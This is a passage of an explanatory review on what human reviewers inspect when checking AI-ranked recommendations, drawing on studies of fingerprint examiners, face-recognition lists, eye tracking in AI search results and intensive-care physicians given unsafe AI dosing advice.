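# Where people look when they check an AI system's recommendations

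## What a reviewer checks in a ranked recommendation, and how attention is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person inspects what a system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a system might compare one record with a database and return ten candidate matches, with the most likely first, much like the lists fingerprint examiners use. If the reviewer has time to inspect only three, the other seven go unchecked, as does every record left off the list. The reviewer's choice of three therefore determines which of the system's mistakes they can catch.

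Researchers disagree about what reviewers check in a ranked recommendation. Some think reviewers mostly check whatever the system ranked first, while others think they check wherever they feel unsure or suspect an error. Deciding between these views requires an experiment that records what the reviewer inspects and controls where the error is. Few experiments with AI-ranked lists do both, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as supervising a self-driving car.

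A ranked recommendation is a list of options that a system has ordered from most to least likely, suitable or valuable. In a list of ten candidates, the first is the top-ranked option and the other nine are lower-ranked options. A record that the system left off the list is an omitted option. An unexamined option is one that the reviewer has not yet inspected, and it can have any rank, including first.

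Hospitals already use lists of this length. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, an automated history-taking system gave physicians the ten diagnoses it rated most likely for each patient. Among 146 patients who had an unplanned hospital admission within 14 days of an outpatient visit, 11.0% had diagnostic errors, and the accuracy of the list was not statistically associated with the error rate. The study had no comparison group without the system, and its error counts don't show which of the ten diagnoses physicians considered. The limit of three also has a rough counterpart in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), in which 22 physicians read 16 written cases and were asked to name up to three diagnoses for each, though naming three diagnoses is not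 quite the same as inspecting three.

### Two errors, and what a check is worth

Verification is inspecting evidence to decide whether a system's output is right before acting on it. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation makes a commission error. A reviewer who fails to find something that the system ranked low, left unmarked or left out makes an omission error. ("Unmarked" matters for software such as computer-aided detection, or CAD, which marks suspicious places in a medical image.)

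Suppose the true match is ranked seventh. By checking candidate one carefully, a reviewer can see that it does not match and avoid a commission error, but learns nothing about candidate seven. A reviewer who opens the first three candidates and correctly rejects them all has made no commission error but has still missed the match. If the system left the true match off the list, checking all ten candidates would not find it, although it could show that none of them fits.

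Both terms come from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the software induced both errors: participants missed prescribing mistakes when it raised no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Neither task complexity nor interruptions changed this. However, prescribing errors fell dramatically when the software flagged a real mistake.

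The term "omission error" is used in different ways, which makes error rates hard to compare across fields. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) use it for a physician's rejection of a correct diagnosis that the AI suggested. The physician was shown that diagnosis, whereas a prescribing mistake that triggers no alert has to be found without help, so a remedy for one problem may not work for the other.

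Checking also takes time and effort. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, note that people weigh these against the incentive to verify, and that some experimenters build in the trade-off, for example with a 30-second penalty for each verification. The value of information measures how much better the decision is expected to be after a check than before it, minus a deduction for the time and effort of checking. Suppose that accepting the right match is worth 100 points, accepting a wrong one is worth nothing, and the first candidate is right 80% of the time. Accepting it without checking is worth 80 points on average. If a check always exposes a wrong match, and sending such a case on for a fuller search is worth 50 points, the expected value with the check is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If the deduction for checking is 4 points, the check has a net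 value of 90 − 80 − 4 = 6 points. A check has no benefit if its result could not change the decision.

### Recording what the reviewer inspects

Process tracing records what a person inspects, and in what order, while making a decision. Eye tracking does this without asking the person to do anything unusual. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* that people see fine detail only around the fovea, a small central part of the retina, so their eyes must move to whatever they want to inspect closely. The eyes jump (a saccade) and then pause (a fixation).

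Before the experiment, the researcher divides the display into areas of interest, here one box for each of the ten candidates. Software then assigns every fixation to a box. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend in a box, a revisit is a return to a box they had left, and a transition is a move from one box to another. A reviewer whose gaze runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 makes four transitions, revisits candidate one twice and leaves eight candidates unexamined. Another reviewer could spend the same total time looking, with a gaze that runs 1, 4, 7, and make two transitions and no revisits while leaving seven candidates unexamined.

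An option's place on the screen makes gaze records harder to interpret. A position effect is a change in attention or choice caused by an option's place in a list rather than its content. If the system's top recommendation always appears first, researchers can't tell whether reviewers looked at it because the system favoured it or because they started at the top. Varying the order separates the two explanations, but many studies lack this kind of control. Only seven of the 18 non-randomised studies that Resulbegoviq and colleagues appraised dealt adequately with confounding factors, and one comparison of AI feedback with a teacher's feedback kept each source on a fixed side of the screen. Data quality is also a weak point. A randomised study of subtitles lost about 23% of its recruits after screening for usable gaze recordings.

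Clicks and opened pages are much easier to collect, since a working system can log them, but they are coarser. A reviewer who reads a candidate's name and score in the list and dismisses the candidate leaves no click. In a talk included in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023), Martijn Willemsen of Eindhoven University of Technology argued that simple click records reveal too little about how people decide. He and his colleagues had shown people lists of film titles and displayed the poster and further details only while the cursor hovered over a title, which let them count the recommendations people inspected. A list of 20 took more effort than a list of five, made choosing harder and left people less satisfied. In other work, his group asked why users ignore recommended items and found quite different reasons,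 some of which were grounds for showing the item again. The lack of a click therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user considered an option and rejected it.

Mouselab, which Payne and colleagues introduced in 1988, tracks what people look at by hiding each piece of information until they click on it. As Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) describe it in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, the participant chooses among gambles laid out in a table. The first row holds the probability of each outcome, and the rows below hold what each gamble pays under that outcome. Each click uncovers one cell, and the participant can pick a gamble at any point. The sequence of clicks shows which information the participant considered and when. A later version, Mouselab-MDP, replaces the table with a network of points that hide gains and losses. It charges a small fee for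 each click, so the participant must also judge whether another look is worth the fee. Researchers went through such click records by hand and identified 79 distinct planning strategies.

The method is easy to apply to the ten candidates. The experimenter hides the evidence for each one and lets the reviewer open up to three. If a reviewer never opens candidate seven, the experimenter knows they did not see its evidence. But glancing at evidence on an ordinary screen takes almost no effort, while uncovering it takes a deliberate act, so people may well check less evidence in the experiment than they do at work.

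### Scoring what the reviewer catches

A record of attention does not show whether the reviewer caught any errors. To find that out, the experimenter must know which recommendations were wrong and compare them with the reviewer's decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes this comparison for accept-or-override decisions and names the four possible outcomes: correct adherence, corrective override, detrimental adherence and detrimental override. These correspond to the four cells of signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". In the invented counts below, a reviewer judges 200 top-ranked options, 40 of them wrong, and the "signal" to detect is a wrong recommendation.

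| | Recommendation wrong (40) | Recommendation right (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | 24 hits (corrective override) | 16 false alarms (detrimental override) |
| Reviewer accepts it | 16 misses (detrimental adherence) | 144 correct acceptances (correct adherence) |

The 16 misses are commission errors. The hit rate is 24/40 = 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 16/160 = 0.10. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between them:

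d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53

A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often. (In medicine "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.) The criterion, c, measures the reviewer's leaning towards one answer:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51

A positive criterion means the reviewer leans towards accepting recommendations. A second reviewer might reject 34 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 48 of the 160 right ones. The hit rate would rise to 0.85 and the false-alarm rate to 0.30, giving a d′ of 1.56 and a criterion of −0.26. This reviewer catches ten more errors than the first, but is barely better at telling right from wrong and is mainly more willing to reject. An experiment that reports only the number of errors caught would not show whether a reviewer was more discerning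 or just rejected more.

Accuracy and agreement can also mislead. Someone who accepts all 200 recommendations without looking is right 80% of the time, while the second reviewer, who catches 34 errors, is right only 73% of the time. The second reviewer still does better if accepting a wrong match is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out more generally that agreement with an AI system does not reveal whether a person could tell its good advice from its bad. They separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and divide faulty reliance into over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 tested novices, so results from this literature may not hold for trained examiners or physicians.

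For ranked lists, the table doesn't show whether a reviewer who rejects a wrong candidate then finds the true match. Suppose the true match was lower on the list in all 40 wrong cases, and the first reviewer rejected 24 wrong candidates and then found the true match nine times. The reviewer would have missed the match in 31 of the 40 lists, although the table records 24 hits. To measure omission errors, an experimenter has to place targets where the system did not point and count how many the reviewer finds.

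### What a long look can mean

Resulbegoviq and colleagues advise against skipping the scoring and treating a long look as a check, because one gaze pattern can have several causes. People may look at something for a long time because they are interested, are having difficulty or are trying to verify it, and they may look back to make a useful comparison or because they are confused. Attention can also shift without the eyes moving. The researchers accept verification as an explanation only when the task called for it or when other evidence, such as accuracy, supports it.

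The review covered 23 studies in which 778 participants viewed AI-generated material alongside human-made or other comparison material. No single gaze pattern held across text, images and video. When the task or other outcomes allowed long viewing to be interpreted, it was associated with difficulty, uncertainty or checking more often than with liking. For example, AI-generated subtitles drew more gaze than professional ones and left viewers understanding less. Concentrating their gaze on suspicious details did not reliably help people identify synthetic media. These findings are not direct evidence about ranked lists, but gaze is hard to interpret there for the same reason.

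When people are choosing between options, a long look can reflect preference rather than scrutiny. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people picked the better of two AI-generated images, and the image they picked had received more dwell time, more fixations and more revisits. Their gaze moved towards it about one second before they responded. The researchers could predict the choice from gaze alone with 68% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Frequent switching between the images was associated with low confidence. Reviewing a ranked list is partly a choice of this kind. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on the top-ranked option could be testing it or settling on it, and only the decisions made when that option is wrong can show which.

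### Gaze as a sign of distrust

Research on automation has mostly interpreted more frequent looks at what the machine is doing as a sign of lower trust. Kohn and colleagues treat verification in general as a sign of distrust, and they describe glances at the automation's area of the display as the physiological counterpart of that behaviour. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* supports this view with a driving simulator experiment. Thirty-five people did a visually demanding side task while the car drove itself, and those who reported more trust in the automation tended to monitor it less often.

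*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people with more trust in how well the automation performs looked at it less. The other two kinds of trust it examined, in the way the automation works and in the purpose its makers had for it, had no such relationship with gaze. According to Kohn and colleagues, measures based on the path of the eyes, rather than on how often or how long they rest on the automation, have given inconsistent results.

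Workload also makes it harder to infer trust from checking. A busy person may stop checking a system they distrust, and there is some evidence that people with too little to do check routinely. The choice to rely on an aid does not establish trust either. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both rely on an aid when only one of them finds it trustworthy. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with a direct question about trust.

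A driver who looks at the automation is looking away from something else and has little reason to do so except to monitor it, so the glance can suggest distrust. A glance at the top-ranked option in a candidate list is harder to interpret. That option is both the system's advice and something the reviewer may be about to choose, so looking at it fits trust as well as distrust. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by defining separate areas of interest for the system's ranking and the underlying evidence. A reviewer who accepts the first candidate after looking only at its rank has not verified it, however long they looked.

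## The view that reviewers check mainly what the system ranked first

On one view, reviewers look more at an option because it is ranked high, and this makes them more likely to accept it. They compare lower-ranked options more quickly and less carefully. If this is right, reviewers should make their commission errors near the top of the list and miss correct options further down. The closest test of both predictions was done with fingerprint examiners.

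### Fingerprint lists

An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches stored prints for those most similar to a mark from a crime scene and returns a ranked list of candidates. A human examiner then compares the mark with the candidates. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions* (2011), Dror and Wertheim altered such lists and sent them to 23 working examiners, who thought they were doing normal casework.

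The researchers generated a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 marks of medium or low quality. They made five versions of every list, leaving the true match out of one and placing it in the others at the top, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), near the bottom (eighth of 10 or 15th of 20) or in last place. Different examiners received different versions, so the same pair of prints appeared at different ranks. The examiners reviewed 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons.

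The examiners had to judge every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match, so they could not miss a low-ranked match by never opening it. The experiment tests how carefully examiners check lower-ranked candidates when they have to check them all. That is a narrower question than which candidates they would choose to check.

The examiners failed to identify the true match in 502 of 1,832 cases, or 27.4%. The error rates by position were as follows:

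| Error on the true match | Top | Near top | Near bottom | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inconclusive", list of 10 | 10.5% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| "Exclusion", list of 10 | 15.3% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| "Inconclusive", list of 20 | 13.6% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 12.5% |
| "Exclusion", list of 20 | 13.0% | 15.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| All errors, both lengths | 26.2% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 26.3% |

These figures don't fit the view well. Examiners missed about as many matches ranked first as ranked last, and chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.34).

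The comparison times fit this view better. Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top than when the same print was anywhere else. The gap between first and last place was probably wider than recorded, because the time for the last candidate included pressing extra buttons to submit the list. The percentages and totals imply that the match was at the top of 920 lists and in each of the other three positions on only 304 lists each. An examiner who noticed this would have had good reason to look harder at the first candidate. Examiners have the same reason in ordinary work, because most successful AFIS searches put the match first, as Dror and Wertheim note.

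Quicker comparisons had more errors, and rank mattered more when the examiner was quick. The researchers fitted an equation to the errors, using the logarithm of the comparison time. At a log time of 3, the equation gives a 55% chance of missing a match ranked below first place and a 42% chance of missing one ranked first. At a log time of 5, which is about seven times as long if the logarithm is natural, both chances are about 28%. This suggests that a hurried look at a lower-ranked option is especially risky. However, the researchers didn't control how long anyone looked, so examiners may also have been quick because they had already wrongly ruled the print out.

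The false identifications are better evidence for the view. There were only 49, and they clustered in the first two places. With each step down the list, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35% in lists of 10 and 42% in lists of 20. In the lists of 20 that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications. Each time, they chose the first or second candidate when the true match was further down.

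Some of these errors may have been accidental clicks. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had reported more than one match on a list that could contain only one. When the researchers removed those cases, the 12 remaining errors were still concentrated near the top, but none came from a list of 20 that contained the match. For lists of 10 that contained it, the trend was not statistically significant with the 37 cases (p = 0.09) or without them (p = 0.10).

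A more basic difficulty is that AFIS puts the most similar prints first, so examiners may have mistaken the top candidates for matches because they resembled the print being checked, regardless of rank. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity can't explain an error on a list that also contains the true match. I don't think that follows, given the study's design.

Examiners judged each candidate separately, so the same person could miss the match and also mistake a similar print for it. In a second experiment, with new prints, the researchers dealt with the problem better by shuffling the candidates in some lists, so that rank no longer reflected similarity. Examiners made 31 false identifications across the shuffled and unshuffled lists, again mostly near the top. In lists of 10, they made more of these errors after shuffling. There were too few errors to test whether they also clustered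 near the top in the shuffled lists alone.

The second experiment also changed the similarity scores that AFIS displays beside each candidate. Stretching the range of scores had no significant effect on missed matches (p = 0.19), and the researchers conclude that scores influence examiners less than rank does. Yet examiners missed fewer matches when the score beside the match was high. Shuffling the candidates led to more misses, but it also roughly halved the average score beside the true match, so either the order or the score could have caused the extra misses.

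A third experiment, which varied rank and scores together, fits the view least. Examiners missed 15.6% of the matches, and the position of the match had no significant effect on misses (p = 0.88) or comparison times (p = 0.30), so the clearest result of the first experiment, the extra time spent on the top candidate, did not reappear. Examiners did spend longer on candidates with higher scores. Together, the experiments support the prediction about false identifications near the top more than the prediction about missed matches lower down.

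### Face-recognition lists

Reviewers of face-recognition results make far more errors. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied software that screens passport applications for identity fraud. An algorithm searched a large database and returned the eight faces most similar to the applicant's, and participants decided whether any of them was the applicant. White (2018), in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes*, reports that in this study the average person made an error in half of their decisions and chose the wrong person 40% of the time.

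Those are mostly commission errors, but we can't tell from an overall error rate whether people favoured the faces near the top. A search algorithm fills the whole list with lookalikes, and that alone could explain many of the mistakes. The problem grows with the size of the database. Dror and Wertheim drew their candidates from only about 3,000 sets of prints, and warn that a search of tens of millions could turn up closer lookalikes and lead to more false identifications. They cite the Madrid train bombing case, in which a search of a very large database found a print so similar to the bomber's that it contributed to a wrongful identification.

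### What a rank label does by itself

An experimenter can separate rank from similarity by adding a rank label that carries no new information. Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick did this in *The Power of Rank Information*, which the American Psychological Association summarised in *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021). In one experiment, people chose among six restaurants. One group saw each restaurant's ratings for food, service and overall quality, another saw only a ranking, and a third saw both. Everyone knew that the ranking was based only on the overall rating, so the third group could have worked it out themselves. Yet 42% of the third group chose the top-ranked restaurant, compared with 30% of those who saw only the ratings.

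The label may have done more than attract attention. Another restaurant had the best food rating, but a ranking by overall quality could have suggested to participants that overall quality was the rating to go by. Chun and Larrick found similar effects for gyms, drain cleaners and job candidates, though, and the effect persisted when the labels ran from "#3" to "#8", so an option only had to be the highest on the list, not number one. Participants also spent more time reading about the top-ranked option, and the researchers think participants learned its strengths while overlooking those of the others.

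*Who's on first* found the same imbalance in seven main and five supplementary studies with 4,496 participants, who paid more attention to higher-ranked competitors and remembered them better. The imbalance shrank when the researchers shifted attention to lower-ranked competitors. Neither set of experiments concerned AI recommendations, and a choice of restaurant has no wrong answer to catch. The experiments support the claim that rank affects attention and choice, but it is an inference that a reviewer would accept a wrong match for the same reason.

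### AI answers above search results

Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their ranked links. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people as they completed ten search tasks on pages modelled on Google's, each with an AI Overview above ten links. Participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds on average and at the ten links combined for 14.8 seconds, although the links took up 2.7 times the area and had 2.8 times as many words.

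Viewing time and clicks on the links mostly declined with rank. The first link received 9% of viewing time. In earlier work by Wu and colleagues, it received 31% on a page with only links and 20% on a page with a single direct answer at the top. The comparison is rough because those experiments used different participants and page designs, but it suggests that the answer draws attention that would otherwise go to the first link.

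The overview always came first, so the effect of its position cannot be separated from the appeal of a ready-made answer. Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Allawati and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people looked more at the first ordinary result than at the advertisements above it, and they suspect their own participants read the overviews because they found them interesting.

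More attention also didn't mean more trust. Of the 33 people who gave written answers, 15 found the links more trustworthy, 12 preferred the AI and six were neutral or mixed. Eight mentioned the need to check the AI's summary, and some said they had used the links to do so. They had few other ways to check, since the researchers had removed the source references from the overviews. The researchers didn't vary whether an overview was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the people who read it longest would have caught an error.

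### Why attention might favour the top-ranked option

One proposal is that reviewers treat the top-ranked option as a hypothesis and test it first. Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners expect to find the match near the top and put less time and effort into lower-ranked candidates. This is risky because evidence for the first candidate may fit another equally well.

Suppose a reviewer gives candidate one a 60% chance of being the match and candidate seven a 10% chance. The reviewer opens candidate one and finds a ridge pattern that also appears in the mark. If candidate seven has the same pattern, the odds between them are still six to one. But a reviewer who has opened only candidate one will think the case for it has become stronger. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to open both and look for a feature that only one of them shares with the mark.

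The other mechanism concerns how people weigh options while looking at them. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich and colleagues introduced in 2010, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a limit, +1 for option A or −1 for option B. Whichever option the person is not looking at counts for less. If v is an option's value, d is the speed at which evidence builds up and θ (theta) is a discount between 0 and 1, then at each moment the balance changes by:

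looking at A: d × (v_A − θ × v_B) + noise

looking at B: d × (θ × v_A − v_B) + noise

*Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) illustrates the model with two equally good options, each worth 1, with d = 0.003 and θ = 0.52. The balance moves towards whichever option the person is looking at, by an average of 0.003 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.00144 per time step.

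Suppose A is the top-ranked option, and the reviewer looks at it for 400 steps and at B for 200. Without noise, the balance is 400 × 0.00144 − 200 × 0.00144 = 0.288, more than a quarter of the way to choosing A, though the options are equally good. With the same looking times, B would have to be worth about 24% more than A to bring the balance back to zero. If θ were 1, looking longer at A would give it no advantage.

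The standard model predicts that when every option is bad, looking at one should push people towards the other. If A and B are both worth −1, the model discounts the one out of view, which makes it seem less bad. Eum and colleagues tested this in two eye-tracking experiments in which people chose between lotteries that could only lose money. Participants still favoured the lottery they had looked at longer, and the bias was about as strong as for lotteries that could only win. The researchers conclude that people judge options relative to the worst outcome available, and that attention also gives an option a boost that doesn't depend on its value.

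If that carries over to candidate lists, looking longer at a top-ranked option could make a reviewer more likely to choose it, even when all ten candidates are poor. That is a big assumption, because a fingerprint examiner compares each candidate with a mark rather than judging which is more appealing. Researchers first developed the model for choices between snacks, although they have since extended it to larger sets and perceptual judgments.

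### Whether gaze causes the choice or follows it

People may also look longer at an option because they have already chosen it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) tests this with data from several earlier experiments in which hungry participants rated snacks and then chose between pairs of them. The standard model discounts the value of the snack a person is not looking at. This discount removes more value when both snacks are highly rated, so the model predicts that the last snack looked at should then have more influence on the choice. In four datasets, the link between the last look and the choice instead stayed about the same or became weaker.

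The model also predicts an especially large gaze advantage for the chosen snack when people pick the one they had rated lower, because that snack would need extra attention to be chosen. The researchers found no such difference in any dataset they tested.

They then built a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The person makes up their mind, then their eyes move to the chosen snack, and their hand presses the key a moment later. This model was enough to reproduce the tendency to look last at the chosen item and the gradual shift of gaze towards it before the response. It also predicted that people would look at the chosen item even more just after pressing the key, and most participants did.

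But total looking time predicted choices more strongly in the real data than in the new model's simulations. The model also can't explain why, in trials where people looked at the snacks only two or three times in all, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the snack they had seen first. Experiments that steer people's gaze towards one option, for example by showing it for longer, have also made people more likely to choose it. The researchers conclude that gaze before a response probably reflects both the process of deciding and a decision already made.

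When reviewers spend longer on a candidate in a ranked list, the extra attention may not be why they accept it. In the first fingerprint experiment, the researchers chose where to put the match, so rank could affect how long examiners spent on it. But examiners may have spent some of the extra time confirming a match they had already recognised. We can't tell from the total time per candidate whether this happened or whether a longer comparison changed the decision.

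### Lists that don't run from top to bottom

Scanning habits also depend on the layout. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed gaze data from 87 people choosing films on a screen like those of streaming services. Each screen had ten rows of 15 films, shown in pages of five. Across 2,375 screens, people looked at the top-left film about 91% of the time, and their attention rose again at the top right of the first page. On later pages, attention declined from right to left, perhaps because people had just clicked an arrow on the right-hand side.

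Before clicking on a film, people had usually looked at nearly all the visible films in the rows above it, and often at films below it and to its right. They looked much more widely than they would have if they mainly checked what the system ranked first. However, the researchers counted a single fixation of at least 60 milliseconds as an examination, and glancing at a film poster is very different from checking a fingerprint or a diagnosis.

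One result does favour the view. When people looked at a film in the second column, they clicked on it 3.9% of the time if it was in the top row and 1.3% of the time if it was in the sixth. The third column showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the other three columns on the first page showed no significant difference. Kang and colleagues compare this with web searchers' tendency to trust highly ranked results. The researchers who collected the data ordered the rows randomly, but they showed everyone the same 30 screens, so some of the difference could come from which films happened to land in each row. People may also have looked more briefly at films in the sixth row, so position could still have affected how well they examined each film.

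## The view that reviewers look where they are uncertain or sense an error

The opposing view is that reviewers check where they expect to learn something, either because they know little about an option or because something about it looks wrong. Suppose a reviewer has read the evidence for candidate one, and it seems to fit. Rereading it would add little, but candidate seven, which the reviewer hasn't opened, could be a better match, so a reviewer guided by uncertainty would look there. If candidate one had a feature that clearly didn't fit, the reviewer would suspect an error, spend longer on that candidate, and then look down the list for a replacement.

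If this view is right, a long look at the top-ranked option can be a sign of scrutiny. We should also expect reviewers to reject most bad recommendations and accept only the bad ones that look right.

The view is plausible because a check is most useful when its result could change the decision, and several recent models of choice assume that people look where they can get such information. Drivers who trusted automation less tended to look at it more, and people choosing films looked at nearly all the titles in the rows above the one they clicked. But neither result shows that uncertainty itself determines where people look.

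### Unreliable streams of numbers

In *Variability and Accessibility of Information Guide Gaze Dynamics in Decision-Making*, Lee, Tsetsos and colleagues (2024) tested this view directly. They analysed data from 44 people, who watched two streams of two-digit numbers, one on each side of a screen, and judged which came from the source with the higher average. The digits were small and changed three times a second, so people could follow only the stream they were looking at. They could watch for as long as they liked before answering.

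The researchers made the streams unreliable in two ways. They gave one stream a wider spread of numbers than the other. They also replaced some numbers with meaningless pairs of letters, 10% in one stream and 20% or 30% in the other. They varied both independently of the averages, so an unreliable stream was no more likely to be the right answer.

The table gives regression coefficients for how strongly each property pulled people's gaze towards a stream. A larger coefficient means a stronger pull.

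| Property of the stream | First quarter of the trial | Last quarter | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spread | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More letters | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Higher average | No clear effect | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At first, people looked more at the streams with a wide spread, which they had most reason to be unsure about, and the average made no clear difference. By the end, the spread no longer mattered and people had begun to favour the stream with the higher average. Even then, the letters affected where people looked about twice as much as a high average did. The early effect of a wide spread was more than three times as strong as the later effect of a high average.

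But the early effect of spread may be smaller than it looks. The researchers calculated spread from the numbers a person had looked at, which came to only about seven across both streams in a quarter of a trial. A standard deviation calculated from so few numbers tends to be too low, by about 20% on average with two numbers and about 6% with five. Whichever stream a person happened to watch longer would therefore tend to appear more variable, even if its spread had nothing to do with why they watched it. This distortion shrinks as the numbers accumulate, and the reported effect also faded over the trial.

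People may also have watched the streams with more letters for longer simply because they were waiting for numbers. They saw about as many numbers from streams with many letters (13.2 on average) as from streams with few (13.9). A reviewer might similarly spend longer on a blurred fingerprint because it takes longer to read, but that is different from choosing to open a candidate they haven't looked at yet.

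People also didn't gather more evidence about the more variable streams over a whole trial. They took in about 13.4 numbers from each kind and finished less sure of the variable stream's average. If they had been trying to become equally sure of both, they would have watched the variable stream for longer.

People were also more likely to choose the stream they had watched longer, as in the snack experiments. Lee and colleagues suggest that this need not be a bias. People who watched a stream longer saw more of its numbers and so were surer of its average, and people may prefer an option they are surer about. The danger for a reviewer is that knowing candidate one thoroughly could make it seem better than candidates they have barely opened.

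The most useful result for ranked lists is the change in where people looked during a trial. Reviewers may explore first and then return to the option they are about to accept, so each view would describe part of the same review. However, people in this experiment had no advice and began every trial not knowing which stream was better. A ranked list gives the reviewer a likely answer before the first look, which could shorten or remove the exploring stage.

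### Unsafe advice in intensive care

The best evidence that a bad recommendation draws attention comes from *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). In a hospital's simulation suite, 19 intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a monitor of vital signs, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI's advice.

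For each patient, the physician first assessed the mannequin and the data. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour. The AI's recommended doses appeared only after the physician had answered, and he or she could then keep the first prescription or change it. The researchers had made up the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

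Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation. The first described in words how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. The third listed the five pieces of patient data that mattered most to the recommendation, and the fourth showed the three training examples that had influenced the AI most.

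Physicians fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average) than when it was safe (704 times). Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study included too few physicians to tell whether that difference was real.

The explanations were unlikely to expose the error anyway, because the researchers showed the same ones for a given patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe. Physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

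The researchers also measured how far the advice moved each prescription:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

For example, a physician who first chose 200 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 600 and settled on 300 would score 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

Physicians rejected unsafe advice significantly more often than safe advice. But the number of fixations was not strongly related to how much the advice influenced them, whether it was safe or unsafe. With only two unsafe cases per physician, the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship.

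The final doses are also inconclusive. Physicians' final vasopressor doses were much further from the AI's recommendation when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe (0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04). Their final fluid doses were about equally far from the recommendation in both cases (155 ml an hour for unsafe advice and 171 for safe). These distances depend partly on how far the AI's dose was from the physician's first choice, so on their own they don't show how much physicians changed their doses.

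The extra attention may have reflected surprise rather than checking. To find out whether a dose was right, a physician had to consult the chart, the monitor or the patient, not look harder at the recommended number. In a spatial reasoning experiment by Cao and Huang, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, more gaze on the AI's recommendation was associated with more agreement with the AI.

The physicians were also unusually well placed to sense an error. They were trained to recognise a dangerous dose, and they had committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's, so a large gap was easy to spot. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors, the doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. The researchers chose extreme doses to get a minimum estimate of how readily physicians follow dangerous advice, and they warn that the results might be more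 extreme with borderline advice. A reviewer who opens a ranked list before forming an opinion has no answer of their own to compare it with.

### Whether a wrong label draws attention by itself

In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) tested whether attention shifts towards less obvious errors. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful stance towards AI that stops short of rejecting it outright. In their example, a doctor who knows that mammograms of dense breast tissue are hard to read might look harder at one that the AI had classified as cancerous.

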